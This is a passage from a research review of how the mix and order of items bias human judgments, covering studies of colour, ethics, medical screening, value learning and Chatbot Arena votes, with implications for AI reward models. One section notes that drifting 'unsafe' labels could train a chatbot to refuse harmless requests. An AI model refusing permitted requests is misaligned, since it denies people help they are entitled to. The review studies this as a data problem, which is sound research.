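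Speech research has a counterpart to the reward model, a program trained to predict mean opinion scores from recordings. Developers have trained some of these programs on BVCC. In a public competition, every team could easily predict the scores of poor recordings, but the scores of middling and good ones were harder. Cooper and Yamagishi expect a predictor trained on a very wide pool to be worse at ranking systems of similar quality, because its labels contain few reliable differences between good systems. A reward model trained on absolute ratings from a wide pool of chatbot answers would face the same problem, although nobody has run the zoom experiment on chatbot answers to check.

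### Yes-or-no labels when one answer becomes rare

Safety raters often label each answer as either unsafe or acceptable. As models improve, the range of quality in the pool may stay the same, with an occasional terrible answer still turning up, while the share of unsafe answers falls. The relevant change is then in how often unsafe answers appear.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students on how judgments shift when the mix of items changes. In the simplest, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then dropped in steps to 6% by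 dot 351 and stayed there.

The group with a constant share judged the last 200 dots much as it had judged the first 200. People in the other group started calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This change affected colours in the middle of the spectrum, and people still called very purple dots not blue.

Levari and colleagues then tried to get rid of the effect:

- They told 39 students in advance whether blue dots would become less common. The effect persisted.
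- They asked some of another 91 students to answer consistently, and offered some of those a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The effect persisted in both groups. By the size of the coefficients in their statistical model, it was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with no instruction, and somewhat larger with the instruction alone.
- They cut the share from 50% to 6% in one step instead of gradually, which made no detectable difference.
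- They raised the share from 6% to 50%, and people became less willing to call a dot blue.

The remaining two experiments used richer material. In one, 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces, and they judged more of the ambiguous faces threatening once threatening faces became rare. In the other, which is the closest to safety labelling, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies. Other people had already rated how acceptable the proposals were. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it would in fact cause it. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and by the end these students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start.

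The judges rated written texts against a standard they partly had to supply, so the result applies more naturally to "unsafe" labels than results about dots do. But this is one experiment, with student judges and texts of about 25 words.

### The opposite effect, and why feedback matters

Long before 2018, research on airport security and medical screening had found the reverse, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated baggage search in which observers missed a much larger share of guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when half did. Most of the change came from a stricter criterion, meaning that observers needed more evidence before they would report a weapon.

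Experience doesn't reliably prevent the mix of items in a pool from shifting people's judgments. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, had people compare a face with the photograph on an identity card. Participants accepted a larger share of the fake cards when fakes made up 10% of the trials than when they made up half. The 24 professional screeners in the first experiment showed the same pattern as the 54 other participants.

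So rarity can make people either more or less willing to say yes. Lyu and colleagues, who include Levari, traced the difference to feedback. They repeated the dot experiment online, and each person did it both with and without feedback. In the feedback condition, people learned after every dot whether they were right, with the midpoint of the spectrum as the boundary of blue. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 dots. As blue dots became rarer, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they did not. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback condition first did not widen the category when they later had no feedback.

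Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people mainly notice their own answers. If they have said "not blue" twenty times in a row, they may suspect they have become too strict and start saying "blue" more readily. With feedback, they notice their errors. When few dots are blue, most errors are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". In signal detection terms, the criterion moves while d′, which measures how well someone can tell the two categories apart, stays about the same.

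Two studies with medical images tested whether this holds for harder material. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people, many of them medical students, used a phone app to judge whether skin lesions were melanoma. Each block had 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% showed melanoma. With feedback, people were clearly stricter about calling a lesion melanoma when melanoma was rarer. Without feedback, they were very slightly more lenient, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.47).

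In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals looked for blast cells, a kind of abnormal white blood cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter if they received feedback, the professionals less so, but neither group changed significantly without it.

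Across these studies, the stricter criterion under feedback is more dependable than the widening of a category. The widening is clearest when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no firm standard for what counts as a target. Cells have a firmer standard than colours or research ethics. The blood-cell paper reviews work in which telling people that targets were rare made them stricter even without feedback, but Levari and colleagues warned people about the change in base rate and still saw the category widen. This may be because a low base rate is evidence about what a cell is, which people can get wrong, but not about whether a bluish-purple dot should be called "blue".

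### What this predicts for "unsafe" labels

Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's answers to a set of risky prompts are clearly unsafe and another 10% are borderline. Raters flag all of the clearly unsafe answers and half of the borderline ones, or 35% in total. The developer then improves the model until only 3% of answers are clearly unsafe, with 10% still borderline. The share flagged now depends on whether and how much the raters' standard has changed. The percentages in this table are invented to show the direction of each effect.

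| Raters' standard | Clearly unsafe answers flagged | Borderline answers flagged | Share of all answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 100% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Wider, as in Levari's experiments | 100% | 80% | 11.0% |
| Stricter criterion, as in the low-prevalence effect | 90% | 20% | 4.7% |

If the category widens, the developer underestimates the improvement. A reward model trained on the new labels also learns to penalise answers that earlier raters would have accepted, and the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse harmless requests. If the low-prevalence effect occurs instead, the developer overestimates the improvement, and some unsafe answers enter the training data marked as acceptable. Lyu, Levari and colleagues found some support for the missed clear cases in the last row. When targets were rare and people received feedback, they sometimes failed to report even the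 bluest dots.

Which way real raters' judgments would shift depends on how the developer runs the work. Raters who never learn whether a label was right are in the same position as Levari's ethics board, at least if the guidelines leave room for interpretation. Raters who regularly hear that they have flagged something acceptable should become more reluctant to use the label. Most developers probably give feedback on only some items, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues say the effects of such partial feedback are unknown.

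Training could also matter. In Wolfe's study, people were more willing to say melanoma after a block with feedback and many melanomas than after one with feedback and few. The effect showed no sign of fading over the next 80 images and was still present after more than two hours. Blocks without feedback had no measurable effect on later judgments. Safety raters who are trained with corrections on a set where half the answers are unsafe may therefore flag too much when they move on to a model that is rarely unsafe. However, Wolfe's participants did the same task in both blocks, and nobody has tested this with safety labels.

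All of these effects are shifts in the threshold people use to assign a label. Since d′ hardly changes, people still seem to order the items in much the same way, and a rater asked which of two answers was less safe might well give the same label in either pool. This inference from single-item judgments agrees with the dot-pattern comparisons of Mellers and Birnbaum but is harder to reconcile with the reordering of voices in the zoom experiment.

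### The item just before

A pool also affects labels one item at a time, through whatever the rater has just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in datasets that crowdworkers had labelled for language research. Their model predicts each label from the previous label and from the item's true quality:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × (previous label) + β₂ × (expert label) + noise.

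If workers judged every item on its merits, β₁ would be zero. A positive β₁ means that labels shift towards the previous label, and a negative β₁ means that they shift away from it. The model for yes-or-no labels is logistic, so the same terms predict the log-odds of a "yes".

In two of the datasets, workers made binary judgments, deciding whether one sentence followed from another in one and which of two events came first in the other. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 for the sentence task and −0.57 for the event task. In the event task, giving a label therefore cut the odds of giving it again by about 43%. Mathur and colleagues suggest either a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a run of identical answers is due to end. The gambler's fallacy resembles the explanation for why categories widen without feedback, because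 in both, people correct their answers to fit the mix they expect.

Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite effect, with a translation scoring slightly higher after a good one than after a bad one. Workers scored translations in batches of 100, using a 100-point slider to rate how well each preserved the meaning. β₁ was 0.03 for the good workers and 0.19 for those whose work had failed the quality checks. Among the good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the slider. A fourth dataset, of emotions in news headlines, showed no reliable effect once Mathur and colleagues excluded the workers who agreed poorly with experts.

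The figure of 0.03 probably understates the effect. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score from at least fifteen workers as the true quality. Those workers had all seen the translations in the same order, so their average contains some of the bias, and controlling for that average removes part of the effect the model is supposed to detect. A simpler comparison gives a better idea of the effect's size. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging over fifteen workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because the shared order pushed all their scores in the same direction.

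That effect is small compared with the one-point drops in the speech tests, and it goes in the opposite direction. In a better pool, the preceding item is usually better, which would raise the translation scores a little, whereas better pools lowered the scores in the speech tests. Both effects can occur at once, since a rater may lean towards the last score given and still judge every item against a standard that the whole pool has raised.

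Mathur and colleagues expect the bias to matter little when comparing whole translation systems, because each system's outputs follow good and bad translations about equally often. Scores for individual translations remain biased, and they warn against using them to train automatic metrics. Reward models also learn from individual labels. They propose giving each worker a different random order, so that the errors differ between workers and averaging removes them. This does not remove the effect of the quality range, since every order contains the same items.

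## Learning experiments: values learned in one context and used in another

In the rating experiments, people judged each item while the rest of its pool was fresh in their minds. By contrast, a developer who trains one reward model on labels from 2022 and 2026 has to put values from two pools on one scale, though raters may never have compared an answer from one pool with an answer from the other. The closest human parallel is in reinforcement learning experiments, where people learn by trial and error which options bring rewards.

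These experiments have two phases. In the learning phase, participants see abstract symbols in fixed pairs, such as A with B and C with D. On each trial, they choose one symbol and see what it pays. In the transfer phase, the experimenter recombines the symbols, and participants choose from memory between symbols that were never paired, such as A and C. Each original pair acts as a small pool. If people remember what a symbol paid, its old partner shouldn't affect their choice, but if they remember how good it was relative to its partner, they will make predictable mistakes.

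Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, found such mistakes with symbols that paid either a small fixed sum or nothing. Participants always saw the outcomes of both symbols. The table gives each symbol's chance of paying out and how people chose the first time after the switch, before they could learn anything new.

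| One pair | Other pair | Transfer choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 50% | 50% and 30% | 70% or 50% | No preference |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 60% | 80% or 80% | Preferred the one whose partner won 20% |
| 60% and 10% | 80% and 70% | 60% or 80% | Preferred the 60% symbol |

The first two rows come from groups of 30 and 24 people, and the last from another 21. Confusion after an unannounced switch could explain the lack of preference in the first row, but not a consistent preference for one of two equal symbols, let alone for the worse one. The 60% symbol had been much better than its partner, while the 80% symbol had been only slightly better than its own.

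### Choosing 7.5 cents over 25

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, also varied the size of the payoffs. Sixty people learned four pairs of symbols. In one pair, the symbols won 1 euro or nothing, and in another they won 10 cents or nothing. In the other two pairs, they lost those same amounts or nothing. One symbol in each pair gave the better outcome 75% of the time, and the other 25%.

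The favourable 10-cent symbol is worth 7.5 cents per choice on average (0.75 × 10). The unfavourable 1-euro symbol is worth 25 cents (0.25 × 100), more than three times as much. In the transfer phase, which paired every symbol with every other, people picked the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the times it was offered and the 25-cent symbol 41%. These rates cover all pairings, but Bavard and colleagues report that people also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two.

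People even chose some symbols that lose money on average more often than some that earn it. The favourable symbol in the 10-cent loss pair loses an average of 2.5 cents per choice, yet people chose it more often overall (56%) than the unfavourable symbol in the 10-cent gain pair (42%), which earns an average of 2.5 cents.

Bavard and colleagues propose a model that rescales each outcome before the person learns from it. R is the outcome in euros, and V is the first non-zero outcome the person saw in that pair, so V is 1, 0.1, −0.1 or −1.

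- Dividing by the range: R / |V|
- Centring on a reference point: add 1 if V is negative, otherwise add 0
- Rescaled outcome: R_rel = R / |V| + max(0, −V / |V|)

In a gain pair, winning becomes 1 and winning nothing becomes 0, whether the prize is a euro or 10 cents. In a loss pair, losing becomes −1 + 1 = 0 and losing nothing becomes 1, so avoiding a loss counts as much as winning. Full rescaling would erase all memory of the stakes, which people clearly had not lost. The model therefore blends rescaled and actual outcomes:

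R_hyb = ωR_rel + (1 − ω)R.

The average estimate of ω was 0.50. With that weight, the symbols' long-run values work out as follows.

| Symbol | Average payoff (euros) | Fully rescaled | Blend, ω = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable, 1-euro gain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unfavourable, 1-euro gain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Favourable, 10-cent gain | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Unfavourable, 10-cent gain | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
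| Favourable, 10-cent loss | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The blend reproduces both reversals. The first requires little rescaling, since the 7.5-cent symbol overtakes the 25-cent symbol once ω passes 0.26. The average ω was 0.34 in a group of 20 who saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and 0.58 in a group of 40 who saw both outcomes on half of the trials. An annotator comparing two answers always sees both, which is more like the second group's situation.

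An alternative model, in which people value a euro less than ten times as much as 10 cents, predicted the learning phase about as well. It failed on the transfer choices because it can't make an avoided loss more attractive than a gain.

Rescaling helps while the pairs stay fixed, because it makes the difference between 7.5 and 2.5 cents as easy to learn as that between 75 and 25. People with a higher ω did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the transfer phase, though some of that link arises because ω is estimated from people's choices. Rescaling also took time to appear. Actual payoffs predicted choices better than rescaled payoffs in the first half of a learning session and worse in the second. People who could say afterwards that the symbols came in fixed pairs, and how many pairs there were, tended to have a higher ω. If raters behave the same way, a new annotator's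 labels should depend less on the pool of answers than those of someone who has learned what the pool is like.

### Dividing by the range or by the sum

Several kinds of rescaling predict much the same choices when each pair has only two possible outcomes. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) ran eight experiments with 500 people to distinguish between two of these kinds of rescaling.

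Range normalization converts a payoff to its range value, as defined in range-frequency theory, before the person stores it. Divisive normalization, which comes from research on perception, divides the payoff by the sum of all the outcomes in the context, so an option's value depends on how many others are present. For example, an option worth 86 points has a divisive value of 86/100, or 0.86, when the only other option is worth 14. If a third option worth 50 is added, that value drops to 86/150, or 0.57. The 86-point option's range value is 1 in both cases because it is the highest payoff.

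Participants learned options in pairs or groups of three, with payoffs ranging from about 14 to 50 points in some contexts and from about 14 to 86 in others. They saw every option's payoff on every trial. In the main experiments, the best options from groups of three did no worse in the transfer phase than the best options from pairs, and if anything slightly better. This result rules out the simple form of the divisive rule. Participants also chose a 50-point option less often if it had been the middle option in a wide-range context than if it had been the best option in a narrow-range one.

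Plain range normalization overestimates how much people value middle options. In the context of 14, 50 and 86, it gives the option worth 50 a value of 0.5, halfway between the other two, but people treated that option as hardly better than the bottom one. Bavard and Palminteri improved the fit by raising the normalized value to a power, about 3 on average, which turns 0.5 into roughly 0.13. In two further experiments, they made the top option unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials in some contexts, so that people had to choose the middle option more often. Its value then rose to an intermediate level. The curve relating payoffs to subjective values therefore seems to depend on what people choose and attend to, as well as on the payoffs themselves.

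After the transfer phase, participants also rated each option's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings had the same bias, and three options worth 50 points got different ratings depending on how they compared with the other options in their contexts. Choices simulated from the ratings ranked the options almost exactly as the real choices did.

This differs from Mellers and Birnbaum's result with dot patterns, where the pool changed people's ratings but not the impressions they used in comparisons. The likely reason is that people could see the dots while comparing them. Symbols have no visible quality, so people have to compare them from memory, and the old context has already affected what they remember.

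### The same mistake in eleven countries

Most of this research used participants from rich Western countries. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. The prizes were 10 points or 1 point, again with chances of 75% or 25%. During learning, people chose the better symbol about 80% of the time in both the 10-point and the 1-point pairs.

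Participants then made the transfer choices without feedback. Afterwards they faced the same choices as lotteries, with each option's prize and probability printed on a card.

| Better option | Worse option | Chose better, from memory | Chose better, from description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% chance of 10 | 25% chance of 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 75% chance of 10 | 75% chance of 1 | 56% | 90% |
| 25% chance of 10 | 75% chance of 1 | 33% | 60% |

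The last row compares an option with an average payoff of 2.5 points to one with an average of 0.75. When people relied on memory, they chose the worse option two thirds of the time. They chose the better option less often than chance in every country, with no significant differences between countries. In the middle row, the better option has the same odds and ten times the prize, yet people chose it only slightly more than half the time.

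Dislike of risk can't account for the 33%, since the same people tended to choose the better option when they could read the odds. Attitudes to risk in the lotteries did vary between countries. Most participants were young and highly educated, so the samples differ less than the list of countries suggests, but the bias is clearly not limited to one laboratory or culture.

### Perhaps people repeat themselves

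People also choose the favourable symbol in a pair most often. In the 11-country study, they saw each pair about 30 times. At 80% accuracy, they would have chosen the favourable 1-point symbol about 24 times and the unfavourable 10-point symbol about 6 times. A habit of choosing a symbol could carry over to the transfer phase even if the person had learned its payoff without rescaling.

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, make this case with nine new tasks and six older datasets, including those of Klein and colleagues and of Bavard and colleagues. Their model learns actual payoffs in the ordinary way and adds a habit strength H for each option, which changes after every choice:

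- Chosen option: H increases by η(1 − H)
- Other options in the context: H decreases by ηH

Here η, between 0 and 1, sets how fast habits form. The habit term H does not depend on what an option pays. Over many trials, it settles near the share of trials on which the person picks that option. The model bases each choice on payoff plus habit. With the 2018 payoffs and 80% accuracy, the 7.5-cent symbol would score about 0.075 + 0.8 = 0.88 and the 25-cent symbol about 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, so the model reproduces the reversal without any rescaling.

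The most informative of the new tasks changed how often people saw each pair. In the standard version, two symbols each won 70% of the time. One was paired with a symbol that won almost as often, and the other with a symbol that won much less often. On the first transfer trial, 73% of 94 people preferred the one with the much worse partner, as Klein and colleagues would expect. In the altered version, another 49 people saw the closely matched pair 50 times and the other pair only 30 times. Of these people, 71% preferred the 70% symbol from the closely matched pair, which is the opposite of what relative value predicts.

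However, the altered version also made the partners more alike, at 50% and 40%, whereas the standard version used gaps of 30 percentage points. This left a smaller difference in relative value to influence choices. People who see a pair 20 more times also learn more about it, as well as choosing from it more, and they may prefer the symbol they are surer of. Wagner and colleagues did find that people agreed more closely on the value of options they had chosen often. The reversal therefore shows that repetition or exposure can outweigh a modest difference in relative value. It doesn't show that relative value has no effect, and Wagner and colleagues don't claim this.

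Their model fitted best in 12 of the 15 datasets and second best in the other three. It also predicts a result that range normalization gets wrong. The top option gave about 70 points in both a narrow and a wide context. Range normalization assigns it a value of 1 in each, but about three quarters of people preferred the wide-context option, which they had also chosen more often while learning.

Klein and colleagues tested this explanation in 2017 by checking whether people who chose a symbol more often while learning were more likely to prefer it afterwards. They found no significant effect, but with samples of 30 and 24 and a single critical choice per comparison, they could easily have missed one. Wagner and colleagues found the effect mainly when they pooled the same data with other datasets.

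Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose a third possibility, that people reward themselves for picking the best option available and that this internal reward adds to the money. In one dataset, range adaptation best described 52% of participants and their own model best described 45%. Annotators are told to pick the better answer, so they could feel the same satisfaction when they pick a mediocre answer over a bad one.

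### What would separate rescaling from repetition

A correlation between past choices and later preferences can't distinguish rescaling from repetition, because someone who values an option highly for any reason will also choose it more. In a better test, participants would watch the payoffs of both symbols in each pair without picking either, and then make the transfer choices. Rescaling predicts the usual bias in those choices, while repetition predicts none because participants have no earlier choices to repeat. The reverse test would vary only how many times people choose each of two symbols, while showing their payoffs equally often and keeping their partners equally good.

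None of these experiments ran exactly that test, but Bavard and Palminteri's blocked-option experiments come close to the reverse of it. The top option was unavailable on three quarters of trials, and people chose the middle option on 67% of trials, far more often than the top one. The middle option's value rose, which is consistent with the repetition account, but it stayed below the top option's, so payoffs still mattered more than how often people chose each option. Wagner and colleagues found that their model fitted these data better if trials with a blocked top option did not add to the habit, so perhaps only free choices build a preference.

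Brain scans give rescaling some support. Klein and colleagues scanned 24 people and found that activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, rose when the chosen symbol won and fell when the unchosen one won. They found no region with the signals a person would need to learn each symbol's payoff separately, though they acknowledge that such signals may exist but be too brief for the scanner to detect.

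Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the task, so I don't think this evidence justifies choosing one over the other.

### From payoffs to answers

The implications for preference data depend on which explanation is right. If people rescale values, the quality range of a pool affects the values they learn from it, and this could also happen in annotation. If they mostly repeat old choices, the result applies less to annotators, who rarely see the same answer thirty times. Annotators might still form a habit of choosing a type of answer, such as the longer one or the one with headings, but experiments on symbols can't show that.

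The bigger difference is that these participants can learn a symbol's value only from its payoffs, while annotators can read and reread the answers they judge. In this respect annotation resembles the printed lotteries in the 11-country study, where the share choosing the better option rose from 33% to 60%. An annotator who sees a 2022 answer and a 2026 answer side by side should therefore be much less likely to prefer the worse one because it won earlier comparisons.

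The analogy is closer when the answers are rated separately instead of side by side. A developer who merges ratings from a weak pool and a strong one is like a participant in the transfer phase, choosing between values that each made sense in their original context. But participants kept some memory of the actual stakes, which had about half the weight in the 2018 model, whereas a rating of 5 on its own doesn't show which pool it came from.

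## Votes on pairs of AI answers: does the choice depend on the alternatives?

A rater who sees two answers side by side doesn't have to remember how good either one was, so a pairwise choice should depend less on the rest of the pool than a remembered value or a rating does. The Bradley-Terry model even assumes that the choice depends only on the scores of the two answers. This is a case of Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under the axiom, the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. If people pick tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only options, they should still do so when juice is also available.

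When every choice is between two options, the axiom implies a product rule, under which odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

### Two ways for the axiom to fail

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The town then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at 1 to 1, so each of the three options gets a third of the commuters. In practice, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split between the two buses, which doubles the odds of the car over the red bus. This is the similarity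 effect, in which a new option takes its share mostly from the option it resembles.

Similarity also matters with only two options. When the options are nearly identical, people choose based on the few details that differ. If the blue bus costs slightly less than the red one, nearly everyone choosing between them will take the blue one, but the same saving would persuade few drivers to switch to the bus.

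The attraction effect works in the opposite direction, making an option more popular when an inferior version of it is added. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. When another group could also choose a plain pen, only 2% took it, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46%.

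The attraction effect has a mixed replication record. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or recognise the options instead of reading a number for every attribute, and found no attraction effect in any of them. When they added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape, the share of people choosing regular grape fell from 53% to 39%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.06). They also failed to replicate five published demonstrations that did not present the options as tables of numbers, two of them by Simonson and Tversky.

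With gambles, the result depended on how the odds were shown. When people read the odds as numbers, adding a slightly worse gamble raised the share choosing the risky one from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the same odds, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

The attraction effect does not require numerals, however. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found a robust effect among 2,293 people choosing between consumer goods, whether the attributes were shown in tables or bar graphs. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, found that the effect reliably raises an option's share relative to its main rival but only weakly raises its share of all choices.

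Chatbot answers don't come with separate scores for accuracy and tone, so they are more like the drinks than the tables, and the attraction effect is probably weak for them. The similarity effect requires only similar answers, which are common in preference data.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or call a tie. Its leaderboard gives each model one Bradley-Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the product rule holds for 1.8 million of these votes, cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024.

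They used public names and documentation to sort pairs of models by how closely they were related, before looking at any votes. They then added one multiplier to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k(s_i − s_j).

Here s_i and s_j are the models' scores, and k measures decisiveness. Unrelated pairs have a k of 1 by definition. If k is above 1 for related pairs, votes on those pairs are more lopsided than the models' scores imply. With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

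| Relation | Pairs of models | k | 95% interval | k with all ties kept | k in 2025 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

The main estimates use the 1.14 million votes that remained after Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties and rarely compared pairs. Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B illustrate the effect. Their results against shared opponents imply that the larger model should win 60.3% of their direct contests, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 contests between them.

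The 2025 votes come from a later release, which has newer models and about a thirteenth as many votes. The three multipliers from this release together differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004), but each is too imprecise to be sure of on its own.

Launch timing doesn't seem to explain the result. Arena often shows a new model in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor, and voters may have changed over the period. Giving every model a separate score for each week left the multipliers almost the same, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99.

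The effect hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. It matters more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held back from fitting, the scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. Bakshi and colleagues recommend direct votes between the two versions, and estimate from simulations that about 260 would give the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

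### Why shared quirks make votes more decisive

Bakshi and colleagues derive the multiplier from a model that follows Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparisons. A voter's impression of an answer is the answer's score plus noise, U_i = s_i + ε_i. The noise covers everything that makes the answer appeal to that voter more or less than its score implies. It is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the noise terms for the two answers have correlation ρ.

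- The voter picks i when U_i is greater than U_j.
- The difference U_i − U_j has mean s_i − s_j and variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², which equals 2σ²(1 − ρ).
- Therefore P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- Compared with unrelated pairs, whose noise has correlation ρ₀, the multiplier is k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

A voter who dislikes bullet points will think less of both answers if both use them. The dislike cancels in the comparison, so votes depend more on the real gap in quality. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ = 1 and the answers' true scores differ by 0.5, the better answer wins 64% of the time when the noise in the two scores is uncorrelated and 69% when the correlation is 0.47.

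That correlation is the one implied by a k of 1.37 if unrelated models share no noise at all. The other two multipliers imply correlations of 0.37 and 0.20. These are lower bounds, since unrelated models probably share some quirks too. (They are also approximate, because Bakshi and colleagues estimated k with the logistic formula.)

The derivation also shows why no single set of scores can fit the votes on every pair. If A and B are near-copies and C is unrelated, the gap in quality between A and B affects votes more when people compare them with each other than when people compare each with C.

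Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. Correlated noise could produce both the extra ties and the greater decisiveness in the remaining votes. Suppose voters call a tie whenever the difference between their impressions of the two answers is below some threshold. Correlated noise shrinks the spread of these differences, so more of them fall below the threshold, and the better answer wins a larger share of the rest.

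Bakshi and colleagues leave that threshold model for later work and give ties a separate parameter instead. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, reduces the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

To check whether similarity is involved, they measured how alike the answers were. In the 2025 votes, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and once the model included wording, the family labels added almost nothing. In a smaller release from 2024, similarity in formatting was the best predictor, and the family labels still helped. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor in both releases. These are correlations, and answers may also be alike because of the prompts, for example when both models write code.

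### Similar answers or a narrow range?

Related models also tend to be close in quality. Range-frequency theory predicts that people exaggerate differences when the range is narrow, so voters might be exaggerating small differences in quality, whether or not the answers resemble each other.

Comparing unrelated models of similar quality can separate these explanations. For each pair of models, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes between the two with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If the product rule holds, plotting one against the other gives a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model and 1.10 for other pairs from the same lab.

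The slope was 1.08 among the 20% of unrelated pairs with the smallest score gaps, so closeness in quality may have a slight effect. But when Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the unrelated pairs to match the score gaps of the related ones, the slope was between 0.98 and 1.00. Closeness therefore explains almost none of the extra decisiveness in votes on related pairs.

This comparison concerns the gap between the two answers on the screen. Range-frequency theory is about a wider context, all the answers the voter has in mind, and the study doesn't test whether that context matters. It doesn't compare Arena voters who had been reading weak answers with those who had been reading strong ones. The models on the site improved over the sixteen months, and voters judged versions more decisively in every quarter that had version pairs. But the voters, the prompts and the models being compared also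 changed, so these results can't isolate the effect of the wider context.

The pool can still affect the scores by determining which pairs raters compare. Suppose a developer switches from comparing models from different labs to comparing successive versions of its own model. If Arena's multiplier applies, a quality gap that used to produce a score gap of 1 will produce a score gap of about 1.37 in a Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the new votes. This is distribution shift, because the raters' standard is the same, but a one-point score gap now represents a smaller quality difference than before, which matters when developers combine the two datasets.

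### Adding a third answer

A direct test of Luce's axiom requires changing the set of answers that judges choose from. Bakshi and colleagues did this with language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models picked the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments in total.

The main comparison keeps two answers, S and T, from unrelated models and changes the third. The third answer comes either from a model closely related to the one that wrote S or from an unrelated model of about the same strength as that related model. If Luce's axiom holds, the odds of T over S are the same in both cases. If the related model's answer draws votes mostly from S, the odds of T over S are higher when that answer is included.

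When the researchers pooled choices over all prompts, the relative raised the log-odds of T over S by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The shift was positive for all four judges. When they compared choices within each prompt, however, the average shift was only 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09). Two judges still showed a clear effect of 0.12 each, while the other two showed slight shifts in the opposite direction.

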